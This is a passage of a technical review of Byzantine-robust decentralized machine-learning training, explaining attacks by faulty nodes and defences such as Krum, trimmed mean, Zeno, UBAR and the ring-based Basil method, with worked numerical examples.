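# Byzantine-robust training without a parameter server: sequential filtering by performance on logical rings

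## Training without a server, and the faults it must survive

In decentralized training, many computers train one machine-learning model together without a central machine to coordinate them. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data and exchanges only models with the others. The training is Byzantine-robust if it still produces a good model when some nodes send false ones, through malice or malfunction. Most research on this problem concerns networks in which all nodes work at once and exchange models with their neighbours. *Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) instead arranges the nodes in a circle, called a logical ring. Each node tests its predecessors' models on its own data, then trains one of them and sends it on.

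### A model and one step of its training

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a model as a list of internal parameters that a computer uses to answer questions, such as whether a picture shows a cat. The list is a vector $x$ of length $d$. For the small image classifier that Elkordy and colleagues trained, $d$ is 117,706.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a given set of examples, and training is a search for an $x$ with a low average loss. The gradient guides the search. It is a vector of the same length as $x$, and each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding parameter rises. A small move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Because the gradient over all the data is expensive to compute, a node picks a few examples at random, a mini-batch, and computes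 the gradient on those alone. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, g(x_t)$$

Here $g(x_t)$ is the mini-batch gradient at the current model, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that scales the step. If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2, and $\eta$ is 0.03, the new value is $0.50 - 0.03 \times 2 = 0.44$.

The mini-batch gradient is correct only on average. Its typical error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the error. Because of this noise, two honest nodes that start from the same model will send back different results, so a difference alone doesn't prove that either node is faulty.

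### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest way to divide training among machines uses a parameter server, a central machine that holds the model $x$. In each round the server sends $x$ to all $n$ workers, each worker computes a gradient on its own data, and the server averages the $n$ gradients and takes one step. Federated learning adapts this to phones and other devices whose owners want to keep their data on the device. Each device usually takes several steps by itself and returns a whole model, and the server averages the models.

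Gossip has no centre. Every node keeps its own copy of the model and has links to a few neighbours on a graph. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed a simple form of it. In each iteration node $i$ computes a gradient at its own copy $x_i$, fetches its neighbours' copies, averages them with its own, and applies the gradient to the average:

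$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j - \eta\, g_i(x_i)$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is the share of node $j$'s model in node $i$'s average. It is zero if the two nodes are not linked, and the weights at each node add up to 1. Repeated averaging brings the nodes' models closer together, so any one of them can serve as the final result.

In sequential training, nodes take turns updating a single model. Each node receives the model, takes a step on its own data and sends the result on, while the other nodes wait. *Self-Creating Random Walks for Decentralized Learning under Pac-Man Attacks* (Chen, Parag and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which each node picks the next one at random among its neighbours. The update is the SGD formula above, with the gradient computed by the node that holds the model. On a logical ring the order is fixed, and one full pass, a ring round, gives every node one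 turn. The ring is "logical" because it defines only the order of turns. The nodes communicate over the internet and can all reach one another, so a node can also send its model to nodes further along the ring.

With 100 nodes, a server round computes 100 gradients at the same point and takes one step. A ring round takes 100 steps, each starting where the last one ended, so it lasts about 100 times as long if all machines are equally fast. Elkordy and colleagues accept the longer round because small battery-powered devices need not stay active throughout. Chen and colleagues instead stress that passing a model from node to node takes one transmission per step, whereas gossip requires every node to broadcast to its neighbourhood repeatedly. That saving shrinks when each node sends its model to several successors, as the ring defences require.

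### What goes when the server goes

The usual objections to the server are that it is a single point of failure and a bottleneck. A crash or break-in at that one machine stops or corrupts training for everybody, and all $n$ nodes must exchange vectors with it in every round. In gossip, each node exchanges vectors only with its neighbours. If the gossip graph is a ring, with all nodes working in parallel, each node has two neighbours however large the network grows. Lian and colleagues proved that after enough iterations gossip converges at the same rate per iteration as training with a server. They also measured gossip running up to ten times faster on networks with low bandwidth or high latency.

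But the server is also the one place where all the updates arrive together. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, so it can compare $n$ vectors side by side, and one good decision protects every worker. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that without a server, each node is both worker and server. They proposed UBAR, a filter that every node runs on its neighbours' models. They set it a harder goal than a server's filter has, because all the benign nodes must end with a correct model even though the number of bad neighbours varies from node to node.

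The receiver also cannot easily check the sender's work, because an incoming model includes no evidence of how the sender produced it. *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) calls this a major blind spot. The receiver could repeat the computation, but that would require the sender's private data and cancel the benefit of dividing the work.

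### What a Byzantine node may do

The term "Byzantine" comes from the 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared faulty computers to generals camped with their army around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who tell different generals different things. In distributed training, a Byzantine node may send anything, while a benign node follows the protocol. The definition of a Byzantine node covers hacked phones as well as nodes with software bugs or failing memory chips.

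Papers usually assume a powerful attacker. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, November 2026), a ring method, assumes that the Byzantine nodes know all the honest models and can collude. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the Byzantine nodes know the rule the server uses to combine the vectors.

Two assumptions limit the attacker. First, every node can authenticate the sender of a message, so a Byzantine node can neither pose as another node nor invent extra ones. Second, at most $b$ of the $N$ nodes are Byzantine. The designer knows $b$ but not which nodes are Byzantine. A node can also infer little about its own neighbours from a bound on the whole network. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a normal machine knows neither which of its neighbours are Byzantine nor how many. The main ring experiments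 of both 2021 and 2026 use $b = 33$ and $N = 100$.

The assumption about identity is a strong one. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a logically centralized authority, one participant can always present itself as many, except under conditions he calls "extreme and unrealistic". So a system without a parameter server still needs an authority to certify identities, even if that authority takes no part in the training. The bound $b$ also depends on this certification, because a limit of 33 in 100 means little if one machine can register fifty times.

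### How one false vector ruins an average

Suppose three nodes train a model with a single parameter, and their honest updates are 2, 3 and 4. The average is 3. If the third node is Byzantine and sends 295 instead of 4, the average becomes (2 + 3 + 295) / 3 = 100. The attacker can reach any target $U$ by sending $3U - 5$, where 5 is the sum of the two honest values. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server combines the vectors by a weighted sum with nonzero weights, one Byzantine worker that knows the other vectors can force the result to be any vector.

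Distance from the attacker gives little protection in a gossip network. Guo and colleagues showed that under plain averaging, a false vector travels through benign nodes to targets that have no link to the attacker. Each averaging step dilutes the vector, but the attacker can compensate by sending a larger one. If the target is three links away and every node on the path has four neighbours, each step divides the vector by five, so the attacker multiplies it by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 at the start and the full amount arrives three iterations later. In an unprotected ring, the next node takes the false model undiluted as its starting point, and the work of all the nodes before it is lost.

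### Why the benign nodes must stay connected

Filters only remove false models, so benign nodes also need a way to exchange good ones. The benign subgraph is what remains of the communication network after the Byzantine nodes and all their links are deleted. Guo and colleagues assume that within this subgraph every benign node can pass information to every other through a limited number of links. Zhang and colleagues impose the same kind of condition, and their problem statement shows why. They look for one model per normal node, with the lowest total loss, such that any two linked normal nodes hold the same model. If the benign subgraph splits into two disconnected pieces, this constraint no longer requires both pieces to hold the same model. The two groups may then settle on different models, each trained on only part of the data, even if every filter works perfectly.

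Elkordy and colleagues illustrate their ring with six nodes, of which nodes 3 and 6 are Byzantine. If each node sent its model only to the next one, node 4 would receive only false models from node 3, and node 1 only false models from node 6. The benign nodes would be split into the pairs 1–2 and 4–5. Each node therefore sends its model to the next three nodes, so that node 2 reaches nodes 4 and 5 directly and node 5 reaches nodes 1 and 2. The number of successors that receive each model is the connectivity parameter $S$, and only $S$ or more consecutive Byzantine nodes can break the ring.

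Position matters in other networks as well. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 128 nodes, in a network where a few hubs hold a large share of the links. With a filter based on distances, accuracy was still 87% when a random 30% of the nodes were Byzantine, but it fell to 5% when the attackers held the best-connected 25%. A ring in which every node has the same number of successors has no such hubs. Attackers could still gain by taking adjacent positions, so Elkordy and colleagues have the nodes agree on a random order before training starts.

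### The standard attacks

No experiment can try every false vector, so papers on ring training rely on a few kinds of attack. In a Gaussian attack, the Byzantine node replaces its parameters with random draws from a normal distribution, typically with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a sign-flip attack, it reverses the signs of its parameters. Elkordy and colleagues found this attack too weak against an unprotected ring, so their attackers choose at random, for each layer of the neural network, whether to flip all the signs or none.

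The hidden attack, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), is subtler. It exploits the way distance adds up over many parameters. The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, so many small differences can add up to the same distance as one large one. For example, if a model has a million parameters and each benign copy differs from the benign mean by 0.01 in every parameter, each copy lies at a distance of $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$ from the mean. A false model that differs from the mean by 10 in one parameter and matches it in all the others lies at the same distance. A filter that compares only these distances cannot tell the false model from a benign copy, although the single shift can do serious damage.

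The attacker must know the benign mean to build such a model, so this attack depends on the generous assumption about the attacker's knowledge. The attack also works better when the benign models are similar, so in the ring experiments the hidden attackers behave honestly for the first 20 rounds. A defence that survives all of these attacks has still been tested against only a small sample of what the definition allows, since a Byzantine node may also send a vector designed against that particular defence.

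### Like and unlike data

The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if all nodes draw their examples independently from the same distribution, as when someone shuffles a set of photographs and deals them out evenly, and non-IID if the distributions differ from node to node. Elkordy and colleagues tested an extreme non-IID case with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They sorted the photographs by class before dividing them, so each node held only one class. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases in their theory by assuming that all normal nodes draw from one distribution and Byzantine nodes draw from others, so an honest node with unusual data would count as Byzantine.

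A node that holds only pictures of cats will measure a high loss on a model that an honest node has just trained on ships, much as it would on a model from a Byzantine node. The distance between models is no more reliable a test, because training on different data also makes honest nodes' models diverge.

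## 2017 to 2021: from checks on a server to checks by each peer

The first filters against Byzantine nodes ran on a parameter server, and most relied on honest gradients being similar. If all honest workers draw their examples from one distribution, their gradients differ only by mini-batch noise and cluster around the true gradient. The server can then look for vectors far from the cluster (distance-based filtering). It can also test whether each vector lowers the loss on examples the server holds (performance-based filtering). Between 2017 and 2021, researchers moved both checks to the peers, so each node has to run them itself.

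### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Blanchard and colleagues first considered having the server pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two. One of the two sends a huge vector, which moves the mean of all the vectors far away, and the other sends exactly that mean. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks it.

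Their remedy, Krum, ignores remote vectors when it computes the distances. With $n$ workers, at most $b$ of them Byzantine, each vector $V_i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ contains only the $n-b-2$ vectors closest to $V_i$. The server applies the vector with the lowest score and discards the rest. A huge vector no longer affects the scores of the honest ones, because each honest vector has enough honest neighbours to fill its list.

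Blanchard and colleagues proved that the vector chosen by Krum points, on average, roughly along the true gradient if $2b + 2 < n$ and the noise in the honest gradients is small compared with the gradient itself. The first condition allows at most 8 of 20 workers to be Byzantine. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) pointed out in *Zeno* that the second gets harder to meet as the model improves, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise may stay large. Krum is also slow with many workers because it compares every pair of vectors.

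The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the $n$ values that the workers sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the others:

$$\mathrm{Trmean}_b = \frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{k=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(k)}$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. For the earlier values 2, 3 and 295, both rules return 3, while the mean is 100. In *Phocas* (2018), Xie and colleagues proved that trimming still works even when the corrupted entries are in different workers' vectors for different parameters.

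Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated what this protection costs. If each of $n$ workers holds $m$ examples and a share $a$ of the workers is Byzantine, the error of training with the trimmed mean is of order

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no other method can achieve a better order. The second term shrinks as more workers join. The first doesn't, so a fixed share of Byzantine workers leaves an error that only more data per worker can reduce.

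### How false vectors stay close

El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited a gap in Krum's guarantee in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. They argued that convergence is not enough, because training can converge to a useless model. In the earlier example with a million parameters and deviations of 0.01, the squared distance between two benign vectors is about 200 if their deviations are independent. The false vector, with its single shift of 10, is about as far from each of them, so Krum gives it about the same score as an honest one. The single shift an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it could be 100 in a model with 100 million parameters.

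This hidden attack defeats rules that measure the distance between whole vectors, such as Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors). Trimming is more likely to stop it, because it examines the shifted parameter separately and removes the most extreme values, such as one a thousand times further out than its neighbours.

But trimming has its own weakness, which *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits by shifting every parameter slightly while keeping each false value within the normal spread of honest ones. Trimming then finds no outliers, and the small shifts pull all the averages the same way. The attack also works on Krum, with fewer malicious workers. In the million-parameter example, a vector shifted by 0.005 in every parameter lies at a squared distance of about 125 from each benign vector, compared with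 200 between two benign ones. Krum therefore selects the false vector over any honest one, and a single worker is enough to deliver it.

Byzantine workers can do harm even when the vectors they send are far from the correct ones. In *Fall of Empires* (2019), Xie and colleagues gave an example with five numbers. Three correct gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the correct gradients but has the opposite sign to their mean, so the model steps in a direction that increases the loss.

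El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a stronger rule, Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly to select a shortlist and then, for each parameter, averages the shortlisted values nearest the median. The second stage removes a large shift in a single parameter. Baruch and colleagues expected their attack to get past Bulyan too, since it gets past both of the methods Bulyan combines. Bulyan also tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum, at most a quarter of the total compared with nearly half.

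### Zeno: measuring the loss instead

Xie and colleagues took the other route in *Zeno*. Their server holds some examples of its own and tests every update on them. An update $u$ to the current model $x$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \eta u) - c\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on a few examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a small constant. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server applied the update, and the last one penalizes large updates. Suppose that the loss is 0.90, that an honest update lowers it to 0.85, and that the penalty is 0.01. The score is 0.04. The same update with its sign reversed might raise the loss to 0.95, for a score of −0.06.

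The server ranks the updates, drops the $b$ lowest and averages the rest. If $b$ is at least the number of Byzantine workers, a false update can survive only by outscoring an honest one, which means it lowers the loss on the test examples or at least does little damage there. The rule therefore requires only one honest worker, not an honest majority. The server draws the test examples only after the updates have arrived, so an attacker cannot fit a false update to them.

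Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. The test with 8 was easy because the faults did not change the length of the gradients, and even plain averaging worked. When 12 faulty workers all sent the same reversed gradient, only Zeno kept training from diverging. The median and Krum failed because they cannot work when most of the vectors are false. Zeno's scores used only four examples per update, and a single example was also enough.

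In principle, a loss test can also detect a hidden attack, because a vector that ruins the model raises the loss no matter how close it is to the honest vectors. But the server must hold representative data to run the test, and in federated learning it may have none.

### Trimming among peers

The first peer filters used trimming. In *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017), the nodes update one parameter at a time. Each node exchanges its value with its neighbours, trims the values it receives, averages the rest with its own and takes a gradient step before the nodes move on to the next parameter. One pass over the 117,706-parameter classifier that Elkordy and colleagues trained would take at least 117,706 rounds of messages.

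Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, removed this burden by exchanging whole models. Node $i$ still trims each parameter separately, but it updates all of them in the same iteration. For parameter $k$ the rule is

$$[x_i]_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{|N_i| - 2b + 1} \sum_{j \in T_i^k \cup \{i\}} [x_j]_k - \eta\,[g_i(x_i)]_k$$

where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours and $T_i^k$ contains the neighbours that remain after node $i$ has dropped the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values.

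The bound $b$ covers the whole network because all the Byzantine nodes might be neighbours of the same node. Each node therefore discards $2b$ values, whichever neighbours it has. To withstand 33 Byzantine nodes in a network of 100, a node would need at least 67 neighbours to keep even one value besides its own. Yang and Bajwa also require redundancy in the graph as a whole. If the Byzantine nodes are deleted, along with up to $b$ other incoming links at each remaining node, a group of at least $b+1$ nodes must still be able to reach all the others. They knew of no efficient way to check this for a given network. In their random networks, it usually held when every node had more than $2b$ neighbours.

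Yang and Bajwa proved that under this condition all benign nodes converge to the same model, which approaches the best one as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes IID data and a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the evidence for them is experimental.

Yang and Bajwa tested BRIDGE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a linear classifier and 100 nodes, ten of which sent random vectors. Gossip without a filter fell to 10.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while BRIDGE reached 89.3%. Gossip without Byzantine nodes reached 89.8%, and nodes that trained alone reached 84.3%, so the benign nodes kept most of the benefit of working together. With a small neural network on ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, accuracy was 95.8% with BRIDGE and 10.3% without it. But trimming works best against random vectors,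 and neither experiment included the small, coordinated shifts that Baruch and colleagues had described earlier that year.

*Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, suggested combining BRIDGE with other server rules (the median, Krum or Bulyan). When a server applies such a rule, it picks one vector and all workers continue from it, but peers apply the rule to different sets of neighbours, so they pick different vectors and may end up with different models. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, showed that many server rules fail to bring the nodes to agreement even when no node is Byzantine. They also found that these rules can give some honest nodes more influence than others over the common result, which pulls the model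 towards those nodes' data. In their test with ten honest and two Byzantine nodes holding dissimilar data, the median, the geometric median and Krum all did poorly.

### How one node can shift every model

A theorem by Guo and colleagues gives the exact message with which an attacker can reach a distant node under plain averaging. Suppose the attacker wants to add a vector $v$ to the model of a benign node $\tau$ links away, and the nodes on the path, including the target, are $i_1, \dots, i_\tau$. The attacker takes the model it would honestly have sent, $x$, and sends instead

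$$x + v \prod_{s=1}^{\tau} \left( |N_{i_s}| + 1 \right)$$

Each factor is the number of models a node on the path averages, including its own, so it cancels the dilution at that node.

Suppose the target is two links from the attacker, the node in between averages four models, and the target averages six. To raise one of the target's parameters by 1, the attacker adds 4 × 6 = 24 to that parameter. The middle node's value is then 6 too high after the first iteration, and the target's is 1 too high after the second. Cutting links to known attackers would not protect the target, because the error comes from an honest neighbour. Any benign node can lie on such a path, so every benign node has to filter what it receives in every iteration.

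### UBAR: first the distance, then the loss

UBAR stands for "uniform Byzantine-resilient aggregation rule", and "uniform" refers to the goal that every benign node should end with a correct model. A node first computes one model $R_i$ from those of its neighbours. It then mixes $R_i$ with its own model and takes a gradient step:

$$x_i \leftarrow \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha) R_i - \eta\, g_i(x_i)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their tests.

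To find $R_i$, the node starts with a distance filter. Let $\rho_i$ be the share of its neighbours that are benign. The node keeps the $\rho_i |N_i|$ neighbours whose models are nearest to its own:

$$N_i^{s} = \text{the } \rho_i |N_i| \text{ neighbours } j \text{ with the smallest } \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert$$

It then computes the loss $\ell_i$ of each shortlisted model on a mini-batch $\xi_i$ of its own training data, and keeps those that do at least as well as its own model:

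$$N_i^{r} = \{\, j \in N_i^{s} : \ell_i(x_j) \le \ell_i(x_i) \,\}$$

$R_i$ is the average of the models in $N_i^{r}$. If no model passes, $R_i$ is the shortlisted model with the lowest loss.

For example, a node with ten neighbours and $\rho_i = 0.4$ shortlists the four nearest models. If its own loss is 0.80 and theirs are 0.75, 0.78, 0.95 and 2.10, it averages the first two models. If the first two losses were 0.85 and 0.90 instead, no model would pass, and the node would adopt the one with 0.85 even though its own model had a lower loss.

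The loss test catches false models that lie close to honest ones, but evaluating every neighbour's model takes a lot of computation. The distance test takes little computation and shortens the list of models to evaluate. The total work grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number.

Working without a server helps here because each peer already has training data, whereas Zeno's server needs a validation set. UBAR reuses the mini-batch that the node draws for its gradient. The node draws that batch after the models have arrived, which gives the same protection as in Zeno. UBAR also measures distance from the node's own model instead of from the median or mean of the received vectors. Byzantine nodes cannot affect the node's data, but they can influence its model, because half of the model comes from earlier values of $R_i$, which a false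 model may have shifted. Guo and colleagues' claim that Byzantine nodes can never manipulate this reference point is therefore too strong.

Guo and colleagues mention an earlier method in which peers compared losses, RD-SVM by Yang and Bajwa. It was designed for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, and ran each check over all of a node's data, which is too slow for deep networks trained on mini-batches.

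### The tests of UBAR

Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 benign nodes. Each pair of nodes was linked with probability 0.4, so a node had about 12 neighbours before any attackers were added. They added enough Byzantine nodes to make up a tenth, three tenths or half of the network (about 3, 13 or 30 attackers). The experiments compared UBAR with BRIDGE and with versions of the median, Krum and Bulyan that they had adapted to peer-to-peer training. They judged each rule by the worst accuracy among the benign nodes, which is stricter than using the average because one ruined model is enough for a rule to fail.

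Against Gaussian attacks, only UBAR produced correct models at every Byzantine ratio on both datasets. Krum failed at a ratio of 0.5, and the median, Bulyan and BRIDGE did not converge uniformly on CIFAR-10. Under sign-flip attacks, the median failed at 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and Bulyan failed at 0.3 on MNIST. At 0.5, every rule except UBAR failed. The table below lists the failures that Guo and colleagues reported under the hidden attack, and the time each rule took to combine the models in one iteration on CIFAR-10.

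| Rule | Time to combine models | Reported failures under the hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.26 s | From a ratio of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| BRIDGE | 0.43 s | From a ratio of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| UBAR | 0.55 s | None |
| Krum | 4.36 s | At a ratio of 0.5 |
| Bulyan | 16.22 s | At a ratio of 0.5 |

The failures at 0.5 are weak evidence about the hidden attack because the rules were used outside their limits. Krum, the median and trimming all need an honest majority, and Bulyan needs three honest workers out of four. The failures of the median and BRIDGE at 0.1 are stronger evidence, but both rules also had trouble in networks without any attacker. There, BRIDGE converged badly on CIFAR-10, especially in larger networks, and neither rule produced correct models when the probability of a link was 0.6. Some of the apparent damage from the attack may therefore come from the problem Wu and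 colleagues described, in which peers apply a server's rule separately and fail to agree.

UBAR also converged slightly faster than plain averaging in the attack-free networks, and to a slightly better model, presumably because it leaves out poor models from honest peers.

UBAR is fast only in comparison with Krum and Bulyan. A node running it spent more than ten times as long on filtering as on computing the gradient, which took 0.04 seconds per iteration. These times come from a simulation that ran the nodes one after another on a single machine, so they exclude the time needed to send models over a network.

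Guo and colleagues proved only the computational cost of the rule itself. They relied on these experiments, which cover three attacks and two small datasets, to support the claim that every benign node reaches a correct model. Wu and colleagues later reported that most earlier peer methods, a group in which they list a two-stage filter, failed under certain attacks.

### What UBAR needs to know and to assume

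The distance filter depends on $\rho_i$, the benign share of a node's neighbours, which there is no obvious way to determine. In the tests, Guo and colleagues set it to 0.4 for every node and assumed that the Byzantine share around each node stayed below 0.6. If nothing is known about a node's neighbours, they suggest assuming that only one is benign and setting $\rho_i = 1/|N_i|$.

This advice is less cautious than it sounds, because the shortlist then contains only the nearest model. If that model fails the loss test, the node falls back on the best shortlisted model, which is the same one. The loss test therefore has no effect, and an attacker who knows the node's model can take the only place by sending a slightly altered copy. With a longer shortlist, the node still accepts a model that failed the test if every shortlisted model is Byzantine and none passes. A node could avoid this by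 keeping its own model whenever every candidate does worse, but UBAR has no such option.

Guo and colleagues also assume IID data, and they left other cases to future work.

In each iteration of UBAR, every node computes a gradient, sends its model to all its neighbours and tests the models it receives. This work grows with the number of neighbours. Elkordy and colleagues, who later compared their ring with UBAR, kept the test on a node's own data but had the nodes take turns.

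## 2021: each node on a ring tests the models of its predecessors

Basil uses UBAR's loss test but not its distance filter or its averaging. The node whose turn it is, called the active node, trains the stored model with the lowest loss. Elkordy and colleagues published a journal version of the method in September 2022.

### How the nodes agree on an order

Before training starts, every node must know which nodes come before and after it. No server assigns positions, so Elkordy and colleagues have each node compute the same order. All nodes share their identifiers and sort them into ascending order. Each node then shuffles the list with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so nodes that use the same seed arrive at the same order. Elkordy and colleagues suggest,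 for example, using $N$, the number of nodes, as the seed, because every node knows it.

This works only if all nodes hold the same list. A Byzantine node could send its identifier to only half of the other nodes. Those nodes would then shuffle 100 identifiers with the seed 100, while the rest would shuffle 99 identifiers with the seed 99, and the two orders would have little in common. Elkordy and colleagues describe no step that prevents this. The authority that certifies identities could solve the problem by publishing the list.

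### One turn on the ring

Every node keeps a queue with room for $S$ models. At first it contains only the starting model, which is the same for all nodes. When node $i$ becomes active, it goes through four steps:

1. It draws a mini-batch from its own data and computes the loss $\ell_i(y)$ of every model $y$ in its queue $Q_i$.
2. It selects the model with the lowest loss, $\bar{x}_i = \arg\min_{y \in Q_i} \ell_i(y)$.
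3. It takes one gradient step from that model, using the same mini-batch: $x_i = \bar{x}_i - \eta\, g_i(\bar{x}_i)$.
4. It sends $x_i$ to the next $S$ nodes, which add it to their queues and drop their oldest model if the queue is full.

The next node on the ring becomes active when it receives $x_i$. In the formal definition, step 2 uses the expected loss, the average loss over all the examples the node could draw. In practice, the node uses the loss on a mini-batch instead.

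UBAR has to average because its nodes work in parallel, so each neighbour's model includes training that the others lack. On a ring, each honest model builds on an earlier one, so the newest includes most of the training in the older ones, and a node loses little by using only that model. A false model has no influence unless it has the lowest loss. The node also doesn't need to know what share of its neighbours are benign, which UBAR requires for its distance filter. Sinha and colleagues treat Basil's rule as the $q = 1$ case of their own, in which a node averages the $q$ models with the lowest loss.

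The table follows the earlier six-node ring, with nodes 3 and 6 Byzantine and $S = 3$, through one full round, starting when node 1 becomes active. At that point, node 1's queue holds the models that nodes 4, 5 and 6 sent in the previous round. All the losses in the table are invented.

| Active node | Losses of the stored models, by sender | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 4: 0.74; node 5: 0.70; node 6: 2.90 | Node 5's |
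| 2 | Node 5: 0.71; node 6: 2.85; node 1: 0.67 | Node 1's |
| 3 (Byzantine) | – | Sends a false model |
| 4 | Node 1: 0.68; node 2: 0.64; node 3: 3.10 | Node 2's |
| 5 | Node 2: 0.66; node 3: 3.05; node 4: 0.61 | Node 4's |
| 6 (Byzantine) | – | Sends a false model |

A model's loss differs slightly from node to node because each node measures it on its own examples. Node 5's model, for instance, has a loss of 0.70 at node 1 and 0.71 at node 2. In this round the four benign nodes take four steps, each starting from the previous benign node's result, as if nodes 3 and 6 were not on the ring.

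Noise can break this chain even without an attack. Suppose node 5's mini-batch happens to suit node 2's model, so that model's loss is 0.60 instead of 0.66. Node 5 then trains node 2's model, and the result lacks node 4's step. Elkordy and colleagues believe this is why training converged more slowly in their tests when they increased $S$, since a longer queue gives each node more chances to pick an older model.

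### What a node remembers

Elkordy and colleagues call Basil "memory-assisted", but the memory consists only of the stored models. Each of a node's $S$ predecessors sends it a new model between its turns, which replaces the whole queue once per round. At four bytes per parameter, the classifier with 117,706 parameters takes up about 0.47 megabytes, so a queue of ten models takes 4.7 megabytes and a queue of 34 takes 16.

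Nodes don't keep scores or reputations for each other. If a model has a high loss, the active node ignores it for that turn, but tests the sender's next model like any other. Basil never expels a node, so in a run of 500 rounds, a Byzantine node can send 500 false models, and its successors have to receive and test each one.

This leniency suits temporary faults, since a benign node that sends a bad model because of a brief memory error loses one turn and can contribute again in the next round. The nodes also don't have to agree on who is Byzantine, so an attacker can't remove an honest node by accusing it. But an attacker that behaves well for 20 rounds and then sends false models, as the hidden attackers do in the ring experiments, faces no lasting penalty for switching.

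In the pseudocode, each node's queue keeps the last $S$ models inserted, which is safe as long as each node sends one model per round. A Byzantine node that sent $S$ models in quick succession would push all the honest nodes' models out of its successors' queues. Sinha and colleagues prevent this by storing at most one model from each authenticated sender.

### Why b + 1 stored models are enough

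For full protection, Elkordy and colleagues set $S = b + 1$. Each queue then holds models from $b + 1$ different nodes. At most $b$ of these nodes are Byzantine, so at least one model comes from a benign node. This holds wherever the Byzantine nodes are on the ring, even if they are all consecutive.

As in Zeno, the benign models don't need to be in the majority. With $N = 100$ and $b = 33$, a node stores 34 models, and 33 of them may be false. The node still doesn't lose any honest work. If only the farthest of its 34 predecessors is benign, the 33 nodes in between are Byzantine, so the farthest one sent the newest honest model.

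The argument guarantees that the queue contains a benign model, but the node must still recognize it. The convergence theorems assume that it can, since they assume that false models have a higher expected loss than benign ones.

The protection puts a heavy load on each node if $b$ is large. Traffic, storage and the number of loss tests all grow in proportion to $S$, so 34 models require 3.4 times as much of each as ten. Elkordy and colleagues therefore calculated how far they could lower $S$ if the Byzantine nodes are at random positions.

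### The risk with fewer models

If $S$ is at most $b$, $S$ or more consecutive Byzantine nodes can leave a gap in the ring, and one gap is enough to ruin the training. The benign nodes can still improve the model as it passes around the ring from the node after the gap to the node before it. But the improved model never crosses the gap, so the next round starts again from whatever the attackers send. If the node after the gap also kept its own model from the previous round as a candidate, it could reject the attackers' models, but the other nodes' work would still be lost at the gap.

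To bound the probability of a gap, take a fixed starting position $j$ and ask how likely it is that the $S$ nodes from there on are all Byzantine. The first one is Byzantine with probability $b/N$. If it is, $b-1$ of the remaining $N-1$ nodes are Byzantine, so the probability for the next one is $(b-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The product of these $S$ fractions is

$$P(A_j) = \frac{b}{N} \cdot \frac{b-1}{N-1} \cdots \frac{b-S+1}{N-S+1} = \frac{b!\,(N-S)!}{(b-S)!\,N!}$$

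A gap can start at any of the $N$ positions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le N \cdot P(A_j) = \frac{b!\,(N-S)!}{(b-S)!\,(N-1)!}$$

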